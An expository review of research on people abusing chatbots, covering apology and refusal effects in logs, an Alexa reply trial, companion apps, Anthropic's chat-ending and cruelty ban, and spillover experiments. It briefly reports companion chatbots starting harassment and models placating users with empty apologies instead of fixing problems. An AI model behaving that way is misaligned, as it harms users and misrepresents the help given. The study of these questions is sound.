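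Other users begin politely and become abusive later. The rate of swearing, insults, threats and slurs rose from 0.84% in the first message to 1.25% in the twelfth. It also rose among conversations with at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% in the second message to 1.25% in the twelfth, so the increase didn't come from civil users leaving early. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands, by contrast, were most common in the first message, at 1.14%. They fell to 0.53% in the second and rose only to 0.74% by the twelfth.

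Zeng and colleagues interpret this as frustration accumulating over a session. That is probably part of the explanation, but these rates include false alarms, and swearing was the least reliable of the common categories. Many of the messages that both detectors wrongly flagged were erotic role-play, and a story can get cruder without the writer getting angrier at the assistant. The pattern isn't evidence for or against catharsis, because a user who calmed down after one outburst could easily be angered again by another failure.

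Searchable's own breakdown of triggers, reported by 葉, found that 52% of abusive messages came after the chatbot had failed to follow instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed refusals or lectures. The woman whose assistant deleted her interview would belong to the larger group, as would the customers in the tyre-booking experiment. Fewer mistakes by the assistant would help these users more than any choice of reply to insults, but would not help someone who opens a conversation with a sexual remark.

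Searchable's data also bear on whether abuse pays. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) says that people are rude in the hope of getting what they want faster but more often achieve the opposite. According to 24 Канал, 31% of complaints that contained swearing had been resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm, clear corrections. Another 35% and 24% respectively stayed unfixed. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, apparently by misreading the unfixed shares.) In terms of the formula for the advantage of abuse, this comes to:

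0.31 − 0.41 = −0.10

So abuse appears to come with a ten-point disadvantage. But people tend to swear after several failed attempts, when the problem is probably hard. A specific correction also helps the assistant more than "this is rubbish", whether or not the user swears. The figures therefore can't show that the same complaint would have worked better without the swearing. They do make it unlikely that chatbots give abusive users much better help than polite ones, which the simplest version of the reinforcement argument depends on.

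Individual users may still get a different impression, since on these figures someone who swears at a chatbot ten times will see the problem fixed about three times.

### Abuse after apologies

Of the ways an assistant can absorb abuse, researchers have studied apologies most closely in real conversation logs. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 cases in which a user wrote again after an assistant's reply, and 59,300 of those replies contained an apology. Using a word list, they flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of those that followed any other reply, a difference of about 15 messages per thousand.

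To allow for other differences between the replies, the researchers compared odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another:

odds ratio = (0.0316 / 0.9684) / (0.0166 / 0.9834) ≈ 1.9

A ratio of 1 would mean that hostility was equally likely after both kinds of reply. The ratio fell to 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 1.66) after adjustment for whether the assistant had refused or hedged, how long its reply was, and the length and stage of the conversation. It fell to 1.25 (1.17 to 1.34) after further adjustment for whether the user had already been hostile.

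Earlier hostility predicted later hostility far better than an apology did, with an odds ratio of about 27. Some of that association must come from people who were hostile throughout, including those who pasted in one jailbreak after another. But the result offers little support for the idea that a single outburst relieves hostility.

The word list used to measure hostility counts phrases such as "stop apologizing" as aggressive demands. People rarely say this unless someone has just apologised, so the measure itself could have produced part of the association. When Zeng and colleagues dropped demands, swearing and slurs from the outcome, the association remained, with an odds ratio of 1.69. The remaining hostility consisted largely of jailbreaks and sexual requests, so they also tried excluding every conversation that contained a jailbreak, which gave a ratio of 1.52. With moderation labels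 instead of the word list, the ratio was 2.19, or 1.64 after allowing for earlier hostility. None of these versions isolates insults and threats, the behaviour that matters most here.

Across models, the relationship was reversed, and those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies. Both results can be true. Suppose two models receive the following treatment (the numbers are invented).

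| | Clumsy model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with an apology | 5% | 20% |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 5% | 1% |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 3% | 0.5% |
| Hostile messages overall | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Users of each model are more hostile after an apology, but the model that apologises four times as often receives about a fifth as much hostility. Companies that train a model to apologise have usually trained it in other ways too, so it may make fewer mistakes and attract calmer users. Looking only at the bottom row would suggest that apologies soothe people, while looking only at one column would suggest the opposite.

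The numbers within a single model don't establish a cause either, because Zeng and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistant had done what the user asked. In a small audit, 57% of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer, so users may have been reacting to the missing answer more than to the apology.

Refusals were even more strongly associated with hostility than apologies were (1.97 with the same adjustments, and 1.72 after allowing for earlier hostility). Since a refusal is hardly submissive, this fits better with the idea that people become hostile when they don't get help than with the idea that submissiveness in particular invites abuse. Longer replies, which probably contained more help on average, were followed by less hostility.

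Zeng and colleagues suspect a loop in which training teaches models to placate people with apologies instead of fixing the problem. They recommend treating an empty apology as a sign that the answer needs improving, and say only an experiment could confirm the loop. The tyre-booking experiment gives some causal support, but only for apologies that come before any abuse.

These records can't show whether a habit is forming, because the 2023 data have no user identifiers. Two messages calling a model useless on different days could come from the same person or from two people.

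### A trial of replies on Alexa

Li and colleagues changed a chatbot's replies to people who had chosen to abuse it, which the log studies could not do. Their chatbot was an entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon let university teams' chatbots talk to its customers. Anyone who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device might be connected to it. Between May and August 2020, the team collected 13,276 conversations that contained offensive remarks.

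A filter looked for the 500 most common openly offensive remarks from an earlier month of use, and for longer sentences that ended in one of them. When it found one, the chatbot used a single strategy for the rest of the conversation and picked at random from scripted replies for that strategy. The similar group sizes suggest that the chatbot also chose the strategy at random, but Li and colleagues say this only about the wording. The chatbot could use a name only if the user had given one.

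The team measured re-offence as the share of conversations that contained another offensive remark. The four types of reply were avoidance, asking why, empathy and "counter". Some replies also included the user's name or introduced a new topic, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?"

| Strategy | Example | Conversations | Re-offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% |
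| Avoid, with name | The same, ending in "Peter" | 867 | 93.8% |
| Ask why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Ask why, with name | The same, ending in "Peter" | 836 | 94.7% |
| Avoid, with new topic | Avoidance, then the question about music | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Avoid, with name and new topic | The same, with "Peter" | 860 | 40.6% |
| Counter, with new topic | "I don't think we should be talking about that." | 1,859 | 47.1% |
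| Empathise, with new topic | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't." | 1,814 | 43.2% |

Changing the subject had by far the largest effect. It roughly halved re-offence, and users who did offend again took about seven turns to do so instead of one. Users who stopped being offensive after a change of subject kept chatting for more than twelve turns on average, while those who stopped after plain avoidance left almost immediately. The redirected users therefore re-offended less despite having many more opportunities to do so.

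A likely reason is that plain avoidance gives the user nothing to answer. After "I'd rather not talk about that", a person can repeat the remark, think of a new topic or leave, and repeating it is easiest. Asking why did about three points worse than avoidance. Users mostly took the question as an invitation to repeat the remark, though Li and colleagues had hoped it would make them reflect.

The paper's summary says that its best strategy cut re-offence from 92% to 43%. The first figure is for plain avoidance and the second is for empathy plus a new topic. The new topic accounts for about 45 of the 49 points. Among replies that changed the topic, re-offence was about 3.5 points lower with empathy than with avoidance, and about four points lower than with the counter reply. Li and colleagues conclude that empathic replies work best, which is consistent with Chin and colleagues' laboratory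 findings.

That conclusion needs some caution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over avoidance was statistically significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. The margins they report for the re-offence rates are about one standard error, half as wide as a usual 95% interval. The interval for that advantage, recalculated from the group sizes, runs from almost zero to nearly seven points.

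Using the user's name gave the lowest re-offense rate. People who tell a chatbot their name might be friendlier to begin with, which would make using it look more effective than it is. However, these users re-offended just as often as others when the chatbot merely avoided the remark, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the result. Hearing their name seems to have made users more willing to follow the chatbot to a new topic.

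The labels also had different meanings in the laboratory. Chin and colleagues' counterattacking agent retaliated, whereas the agent giving the counter reply here told the user that the remark was "very suggestive" and that they shouldn't be talking about it, then changed the subject. That is much closer to setting a boundary while continuing to talk. Users re-offended at a rate within a percentage point of the rate for avoidance with a new topic. The field trial therefore suggests that a calm objection neither provokes more abuse nor prevents it, at least within one conversation and when a change of subject follows.

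The empathic reply, by contrast, expressed sympathy for the user's wish to talk about sex and added "Sorry to disappoint". It declined the topic but did not object to the remark. People who want machines to tell users that harassment is wrong will dislike this reply, even if it gained a few points.

Li and colleagues warn against avoiding offensive remarks and changing the subject merely because it works. They fear that users who are never told a remark was inappropriate could come to believe that such remarks would go unnoticed in the real world. Their trial couldn't test this because it didn't follow users beyond each conversation. Competition rules also kept them from collecting users' ages, so nobody knows how many of the offenders were children. And because they had to keep customers satisfied, they couldn't try replying more harshly, joking or telling users that their conversations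 weren't anonymous.

A calendar assistant poses a different problem from a social chatbot. Asking the woman with the lost interview about her favourite musician would probably make her angrier. The assistant could instead redirect her to the interview, for example by asking what time it was scheduled for, so that her answer helps it fix the problem.

### Companion apps

Replika, Character.AI and similar apps offer chatbots that play friends, lovers or fictional characters. If any machines can teach people how to treat a partner, these seem the most likely to, because users talk to them as partners. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations with these chatbots, taken from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023.

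The conversations were mostly small talk or affection, but in 27% of them an automated filter scored at least one message above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. This figure doesn't measure how often people abuse AI companions, because people post exchanges that are funny, shocking or touching, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme ones.

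The filter also doesn't distinguish an attack on the companion from a line in a story. Chu and colleagues give an example of violence in which the user says they have murdered the companion's whole family. In a role-play about gangsters, that message would just be part of the plot. A user who shouts "I hate you" in character may be no angrier than an actor, but can get the same filter score as a user who spends an evening telling a companion that it is worthless, which could be quite different behavior.

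Chu and colleagues write that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their harassment counts support this only for the opening turn, when 827 users and 679 chatbots first crossed the filter's threshold. Over the first four turns, the totals were 1,947 users and 2,339 chatbots. Some of the chatbots were responding to harassment from users, but others probably started it, since a character written as a bully will harass users unprovoked.

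The companions seldom objected to abuse. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the companions' replies into five types. The companions played along with about 45% of harassing messages and 60% to 70% of sexual and violent ones, and they refused or deflected less than a tenth of the time. These shares are approximate because GPT-4.1's labels matched those of human judges in only 61% of a sample of 100.

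Playing along with abuse differs from absorbing it. When one user swore at an AI companion, it replied in capitals, demanding to know what his problem was. An apologetic assistant gives an abusive user little to enjoy, but a companion that responds with rage, tears or flirtation takes part in the drama. If the user wants attention and drama, such a reply could reinforce abuse more strongly than meek compliance would.

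Chu and colleagues describe the chatbots as actively reinforcing harmful language. They show that the companions' messages became more harassing after users' messages did, but the link was weak. When a user's harassment score rose by 0.1, the companion's next score rose by only about 0.01. They didn't test whether the companion's reply then made the user more abusive. The screenshots averaged five and a half turns, so such an effect would have been hard to detect.

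Some of the reward for abusing a companion may come from other people. When users posted exchanges in which the chatbot had produced harmful text, jokes and entertainment were the most common theme in the replies, making up over a quarter of the topics. Someone who provokes a companion for an audience has a reason to do it again, whether or not it brings relief or the companion tolerates it. Changing the companion's replies might even give the audience something new to laugh at.

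In January 2022 the news site *Futurism* reported on Replika users who said on Reddit that they degraded the same companion week after week, a pattern screenshots can't show. One described a routine of insulting the companion, apologising the next day and returning to pleasant conversation. Such accounts show that repeated abuse happens, but not how many people do it, and users may exaggerate. They also show that affection and abuse can alternate, which a count of hostile messages would miss.

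The risk to users' partners remains a matter of argument. Chu and colleagues warn that companions that reward toxic behaviour could ingrain it in relationships between people, especially among users who have trouble managing their emotions. Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, welcomed Anthropic's ban on sustained cruelty to its models and, according to 葉, said it could curb demeaning behaviour that might spread to dealings with people. Neither the Reddit screenshots nor Searchable's messages measure how users treat their partners.

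Chu and colleagues find that companion forums have younger and more male members than forums about human relationships, and overlap more with communities where people cope badly with their problems. They inferred this from which forums share members, without asking the members themselves, and the findings describe each group of forums as a whole. They don't show that the users who abuse companions are the ones who cope badly, or that those users have partners.

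To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and ask their partners as well, since people who insult others tend to underreport it.

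## What happens when the system withdraws

Some systems respond to abuse by stopping work or closing the chat. Unlike an apology or an objection, this takes something away from the user. Its effect should depend largely on how much the user loses and how soon they can get it back.

### Closing the chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, Claude was supposed to do this only in rare and extreme cases, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed and a productive exchange no longer seemed possible. Claude could also end a chat if the user asked it to. It was not supposed to end chats over controversial subjects, or when someone might be about to harm themselves or others.

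Anthropic's examples of conversations Claude can end included requests for sexual material involving children and for information that could enable large-scale violence. People can make such requests politely, so the feature covers more than verbal abuse. It also seems hard to trigger. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to get Claude to end a conversation, but it kept chatting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may now end extreme conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, and in Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

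Users lose fairly little when Claude closes a chat. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, they can still start a new chat from the same account, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. If Claude closed the chat on the woman whose assistant deleted her job interview, she could go back to her first insult, reword it and continue in a new branch without the later insults.

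This leniency makes more sense given Anthropic's stated reason for the feature, the model's possible welfare. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that in tests before the release, Claude Opus 4 showed something resembling distress in abusive conversations and tended to end them when it could. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether such behaviour reflects any experience. An exit designed to spare the model the rest of a conversation succeeds once that conversation stops, whatever the user does next. A company trying to change users' behaviour would probably make them wait longer before returning.

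Microsoft's Bing chatbot was ending some conversations in early 2023, before Claude did, and making the user start a new topic. It did this to people who were confrontational, but also to some who had only asked about its feelings. Users can't learn much about insults from being cut off if the chatbot also cuts them off when they are polite.

### The ban on sustained cruelty

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced the rule on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The rule also applies to developers who build products on Claude and to those products' users. Most of the other rules in the same list protect people, such as the bans on bullying individuals and promoting self-harm.

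Anthropic intends the rule for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). It exempts common frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, and testing or research on the models (Goa quotes these exemptions more fully).

The rule therefore almost certainly wouldn't apply to the woman with the lost interview, or to most people who swear at Claude because it has failed them. By Searchable's count, failures came before about half of abusive messages. The rule is a much better fit for users like those who described degrading the same Replika companion week after week.

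Someone who insults Claude every evening to unwind would be harder to classify. Their purpose is to feel better, but Anthropic might still consider the abuse needless. If Anthropic accepted venting as a purpose, it would be making an exception for something that doesn't reliably reduce anger in experiments.

*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) cites a reply on X saying that closing chats will remain the main way of dealing with abusive users. It also notes that the policy's new wording doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone. But the policy's general terms let Anthropic warn users it suspects of any violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it, so someone who kept abusing Claude could lose access altogether. The terms also forbid people from using another account to get around a ban.

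Other people have defended the rule without relying on the model's welfare. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, called consciousness "a trap" in comments to the news agency AFP that Goa quotes. Stakeman argued that AI systems reflect what people put into them, and that this was reason enough for the rule. His argument is about people, but it doesn't show whether closing a chat improves what they put in.

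Anthropic has said that the vast majority of users will never have Claude end a chat. Goa points out that the company has published no figures to check this against. Even an exact rate wouldn't show how users behaved after Claude ended their chats.

### What eight models wrote under sustained abuse

Guey and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of how current models withdraw. Their audit included 448 scripted conversations. The user became abusive in 384 of them and stayed frustrated but made no personal insults in the other 64. The requests concerned coding, facts, planning or writing. Three other language models classified each reply by majority vote.

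These are the counts for the last reply in each model's 48 abusive conversations.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Said help was available | Did visible work | Set a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
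| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Models from the same company could differ as much as models from rival companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never declared a conversation over and usually kept working, while its GPT-5.6 Sol declared the conversation over in nearly a third of cases. A user who switched from one to the other would face quite different consequences for the same insult.

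Gemini left conversations most often but never objected to how the user had treated it. A typical farewell was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which a user could easily read as obeying a dismissal. A withdrawal meant to discourage abuse probably needs to mention the abuse, since otherwise the user has to guess why the system left.

Both Claude models said in every final reply that they were still available, but they did visible work in only seven or eight of those replies. The offer is useful to users who calm down, because they can get help with their next message. Users who keep swearing get no code, even though the offer still stands.

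Under the operant theory, this arrangement should discourage abuse, because it makes help depend on the user's tone. If each model would have done the work for a civil user every time, which seems likely for harmless tasks, the advantage of abuse would be:

Claude Fable 5: 7/48 − 1 ≈ −0.85

Grok 4.5: 44/48 − 1 ≈ −0.08

So an abusive user would lose Claude Fable 5's help in about 17 out of 20 replies, and Grok 4.5's in fewer than two. These figures are rough because the classifying models saw only one user message and one reply at a time, couldn't always tell what work the user wanted, and didn't check whether the work was any good.

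The gap between Gemini and Claude in declared endings (hard disengagement) is more certain than the exact number of times Claude stepped back (soft withdrawal). In the main comparison with human labels, the F1 score was 0.836 for hard disengagement and 0.644 to 0.675 for soft withdrawal, where 1 is a perfect match.

Neither Claude model tested by Guey and colleagues declared an unconditional end to the conversation, although Claude can close extreme chats in Anthropic's own products. The two facts are compatible because the study recorded only text, through a developer interface, and five messages may be too few to reach the point where Claude would close a chat as a last resort.

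Because Guey and colleagues wrote all the user messages in advance, the abuse continued whatever the model replied. A real user might have apologised after the first objection, given up, or become angrier.

### Time-out and extinction

Psychologists have studied withdrawal for decades, mostly with children and animals, and distinguish two ways it can reduce a behaviour. In a time-out, someone who misbehaves loses access to things they enjoy for a short time. For example, a child who hits another child has to leave the game for a few minutes. In extinction, the behaviour stops producing the result that kept it going, as when a father no longer gives biscuits to a screaming toddler.

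An assistant could use either time-out or extinction. If it stopped all work for five minutes after an insult, that would be a time-out. If it kept working on the calendar but stopped apologising, that would be extinction, provided the apologies were what the user enjoyed.

That condition is hard to meet, because extinction works only if the designer has identified the right reward. The reward may be an apology for one user, answers that seem better for another, and amusing people on Reddit for a third. If a user swears because it relieves tension, the assistant can't withhold the reward, since the relief comes from the swearing itself.

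Ending a chat may even reward a user who is trying to provoke a reaction, since they could post a screenshot of Claude ending the chat as a trophy. The jokes under the Reddit posts that Chu and colleagues studied suggest the screenshot would find an audience.

Extinction can also make behaviour worse before it improves. When a lift doesn't come, people often press the button harder and more often before they take the stairs. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, and it is less common than its reputation suggests. In *Prevalence of the Extinction Burst and Its Attenuation During Treatment*, Lerman and Iwata (1995) found an initial increase in the behaviour in 24% of 113 sets of data on extinction. A burst seemed less likely when extinction was combined with other measures, such as rewarding a better behaviour.

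The trial of replies on Alexa fits that last point reasonably well, since repeat offences fell sharply only when the chatbot gave users a new topic. An assistant that stops responding to insults should therefore make clear what it will respond to.

Bursts are a particular problem if the system gives in to them. A father who holds out for ten minutes and then hands over the biscuits has taught his son to scream for ten minutes. Something similar could happen with chatbots that announce they are leaving but remain able to reply. In Guey and colleagues' conversations, models declared an unconditional end four times at the fourth message. The script then sent a more abusive fifth message, and only one of the four declared an end again. Four cases are very few, and the models may still have refused to work in the other three conversations, but a user who saw a model fail to stand by its farewell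 would have a reason to try a harsher insult next time.

A real closure can't lapse in this way, but it is less effective if the user can start a new chat immediately. The time-out then lasts only as long as it takes to click a button. Extinction is also weakened, because the new chat can supply the same apologies or drama as the old one. The user then gets the reward only some of the time, which tends to make a behaviour more persistent.

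Closing a chat also hurts the wrong users most. Someone who has spent three hours explaining a project to an assistant can lose a lot of work, while someone who opened the chat to insult it loses nothing. Letting users go back and edit an earlier message protects that work, which makes the closure a weaker but fairer penalty.

Even a short break might help a user cool off, whether or not it works as a penalty. In Bushman's experiment, insulted students who sat quietly for two minutes were less angry than those who hit a bag while thinking about their critic. But a user could also spend the break composing a more detailed complaint, and dwelling on the grievance seems to keep anger going.

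A break might also interrupt a run of hostility. Zeng and colleagues found that users who had already been hostile in a conversation were far more likely to be hostile again. Starting a new conversation could help if this is partly because the earlier one had gone badly, but not if it's because some people are hostile in every conversation.

### A tortoise that hides and a warning on Twitter

*Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot tortoise that several children can play with at once. Shelly responds to gentle touch with coloured lights and movements. When a child hits it, it pulls its head and legs into its shell and stops playing for a while. The researchers tried hiding times of seven, 14 and 28 seconds, and found that 14 seconds reduced abuse the most.

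The finding that a middle length worked best fits the theory of time-out. If Shelly hides for only a few seconds, children may find it fun to startle, so hitting it becomes part of the game. If it hides for too long, they may wander off before they learn that it comes back. Clicking "new chat" takes even less time than Shelly's shortest retreat, though retyping a request takes longer.

Shelly also had the advantage of group play. When one child's blow stopped the game for everybody, the other children had a reason to object, whereas an adult who insults an assistant alone faces no such pressure. The experiment also involved blows rather than words, and it measured behaviour only during play, so it doesn't show whether children were gentler with other toys or with one another afterwards.

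Adults on social media are a closer match for chatbot users in some ways, because they type their abuse and have accounts to lose. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings on about 4,300 Twitter users who followed accounts that Twitter had recently suspended. Users were randomly assigned to receive one of several warnings or none. The warnings named the suspended account, suggested that it was suspended for hateful language, and said that the user could be suspended too.

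A warning reduced the share of a user's tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10% over the following week. The most politely phrased warnings may have reduced it by 15% to 20%. These are relative reductions, so a user with hateful language in ten of every hundred tweets would drop to nine, or to about eight with the politest version. The change is modest, but it came from a single message from a stranger and did not require suspending anyone's account.

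The comparison with chatbots has limits. The Twitter users were being hateful about people, and they stood to lose followers and years of posts. An abusive chatbot user may care much less about losing an account that holds a few old conversations. The warnings were also unusually believable because each user could see that an account they followed had just disappeared, whereas few people know anyone whose chat Claude has ended.

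Still, the trial suggests that systems should warn users before penalizing them. Claude can redirect a user without giving this warning, for example by saying "Let's get back to your essay" without mentioning that another insult may end the chat.

### Who loses when an assistant leaves

One objection to withdrawal is that some abusive users are in distress and may have nobody else to talk to. To address this, Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk. It also wants Claude to respond with compassion to people who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to direct them to helplines, professionals, or friends and family.

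An exception for users in danger can protect only those whose risk the model detects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 chats become abusive enough to close and 20 of those users are in danger. If the model detects 90% of the users in danger, it will still close the chats of the other two. The exception also doesn't cover users who are miserable but not in danger, and there are many more of them.

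A pause that lets the user return carries less risk here than ending the conversation for good, especially if the reply addresses whatever is worrying the user. Withdrawing completely also removes the kind of conversation that left people less angry in the experiments with sympathetic chatbots. But letting a user's abuse go without consequence doesn't necessarily help him. The chatbot may be his only company partly because people won't tolerate the same treatment.

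Withdrawal could also punish users whose complaints are justified. The assistant did delete the woman's interview, and leaving would add a second failure to the first. Anthropic's exemption for frustration addresses this risk, and the audit offers some evidence that models can tell frustration from abuse. On the tasks that appeared in both kinds of script, Guey and colleagues found hard disengagement in 11 of 96 abusive conversations (11.5%) and 1 of 64 frustrated ones (1.6%). The scripts also differed in other ways, so the insults may not explain the whole gap. The comparison counts only declared endings, and the models might have paused with some frustrated users instead.

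The harder case is a user who has a fair complaint and calls the assistant a moron while making it. The audit can't show how models treat such a user, because its scripted abuse escalated no matter how good the answers were. It does show that a model can help and object in the same reply. From the table, GPT-5.5 must have done visible work and set a boundary in the same reply at least 26 times out of 48, and Grok 4.5 at least 32 times. When the assistant made the mistake, that seems clearly better than leaving, because it fixes the problem and still tells the user that the insult was unwelcome.

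The remaining objection is that users will just take their abuse elsewhere. If Gemini ends a chat, the user can paste the same message into Grok, which will probably respond. No company can prevent this alone, though each could check whether its own abusive users return in new chats.

Research on Reddit gives mixed evidence on whether people shut out of one place take their abuse to another. In 2015 the site closed several hateful forums. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied two of them in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) and found that many of their users left the site. Those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. But the researchers couldn't follow the people who left, who may have been the worst offenders. Closing a forum also breaks up a group whose members encourage one another, whereas a person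 who abuses a chatbot in private needs no group.

Users might also redirect their abuse to people, as the old argument about safer targets implies. If a man shouts at a smart speaker instead of his children, he could direct his anger at them when the speaker switches itself off. This risk is a reason for caution in homes where someone is already violent, but the argument assumes that shouting at the speaker uses up anger that would otherwise reach the family. The venting experiments do little to support that assumption.

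A company could test much of this by randomly assigning abusive users to a warning, a five-minute pause or a closed chat, and counting each user's abusive messages across all chats for some months. It would also have to count the users who quit. If ten users each send ten abusive messages a month and five of them leave for another service, the company's total falls from 100 to 50 without anyone becoming less abusive.

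## Experiments on carry-over from machines to people

A company that tracked its abusive users for months would learn how they treat its chatbot, but not how they treat their colleagues. To study carry-over, researchers have people interact with a machine and then give them a chance to be generous or harsh to a person. The interactions with the machine usually last minutes, and the harm people can do afterwards is slight, such as giving a stranger's joke a low rating. Very few of these experiments involve any abuse.

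### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to Jamie

The closest test so far comes from *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). American supervisors worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints about a product. After the first draft, each supervisor asked twice for improvements, using a randomly assigned tone. One group praised the model and encouraged it to feel proud, another blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, a third expressed anger, and a fourth stayed neutral. The supervisors kept the same tone when they asked whether the company should warn its customers, at the risk of collapse and 200 lost jobs.

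Each supervisor then answered an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who admitted forgetting a critical test before a product's release. They had five minutes and were not allowed to use AI. To catch anyone who did, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious" and threw out the 19 replies that contained it. Two raters who didn't know which tone each person had used scored 151 emails from 1 to 5.

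| What the raters scored | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Bernays and colleagues report. They are medium to large by the usual convention, but they compare blame with praise. The researchers report no reliable difference between the emails of people who blamed ChatGPT and those of people who stayed neutral, so the effects may come as much from praise making people gentler as from blame making them harsher. In their discussion, they omit the comparison with neutral and conclude that people become more hostile after blaming ChatGPT.

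The experiment also found no difference for people who expressed anger, though anger is arguably as close to verbal abuse as telling a model to be ashamed. With about 38 emails per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 or more. It could easily have missed a moderate effect of anger, and the effects it did find are probably overestimates, because smaller ones would not have been statistically significant.

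Like the participants in Chin and colleagues' experiment, these supervisors had not chosen their tone. Someone told to shame a chatbot for several minutes may assume that the researchers want a stern manager, and write to Jamie accordingly. The two situations were also very similar, since both involved a faulty product and required the supervisor to respond to inadequate work. If habits carry over mainly between similar settings, they should show up most clearly here. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the woman whose assistant deleted her job interview will be rude to the dentist's receptionist.

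Everybody used the same model, which had no instructions about how to handle blame or anger, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot that objected to being shamed would have led to kinder emails.

The experiment also bears on whether abuse gets better results from the model. Four other raters scored how much the model's public statement improved over the two further requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with blame and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Only praise and anger were reliably better than neutral. A user who is sometimes angry and sometimes neutral could therefore learn that anger works, though one who tried praise would find that it worked at least as well.

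### Harsher judges after three minutes with a bot

The supervisors' emails could reflect the blaming, but people may also behave differently after dealing with any machine. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on the second possibility, with 1,261 participants in total. Each participant spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed that the partner was an AI, and others that it was a person called Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions to make it sound like an AI or a person.

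They then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant, Taylor, on a scale from 1 to 10. People who thought they had been working with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (effect size d = 0.24). In the second experiment, the effect was similar whether Taylor would see the rating (d = 0.24) or only the researchers would (d = 0.21), so the people who had worked with "Alex" were not just being tactful.

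If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, d converts into the chance that a random member of one group is harsher than a random member of the other:

chance = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.24 / 1.41) ≈ 0.57

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. So the person who had worked with an "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This difference would be too small to notice in one colleague, but it might matter to a firm where thousands of people mark essays or interview applicants straight after using a chatbot.

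Tey and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the "AI" group found Taylor's captions disappointing because they had written better ones themselves. A separate panel of 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny. But no group worked alone, so a few minutes of joking with "Alex" may have put people in a kinder mood toward strangers, rather than the AI making anyone harsher.

People were more demanding with an "AI" partner (by about half a standard deviation) and a little less warm, but not measurably less polite. The carry-over therefore followed a demanding manner rather than rudeness, which fits norm leakage better than it fits a theory about abuse.

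The effect also didn't depend on how much experience people had with chatbots, though heavy users should show more carry-over if norms leak between the two settings and less if people keep separate rules for each. However, Tey and colleagues excluded people who had hardly used AI, who are most likely to confuse the two settings, and heavy users differ from light users in many other ways.

### Cheating a bot, then playing with a person

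The largest experiments used a game in which people could exploit a machine. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play the prisoner's dilemma for a small bonus. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

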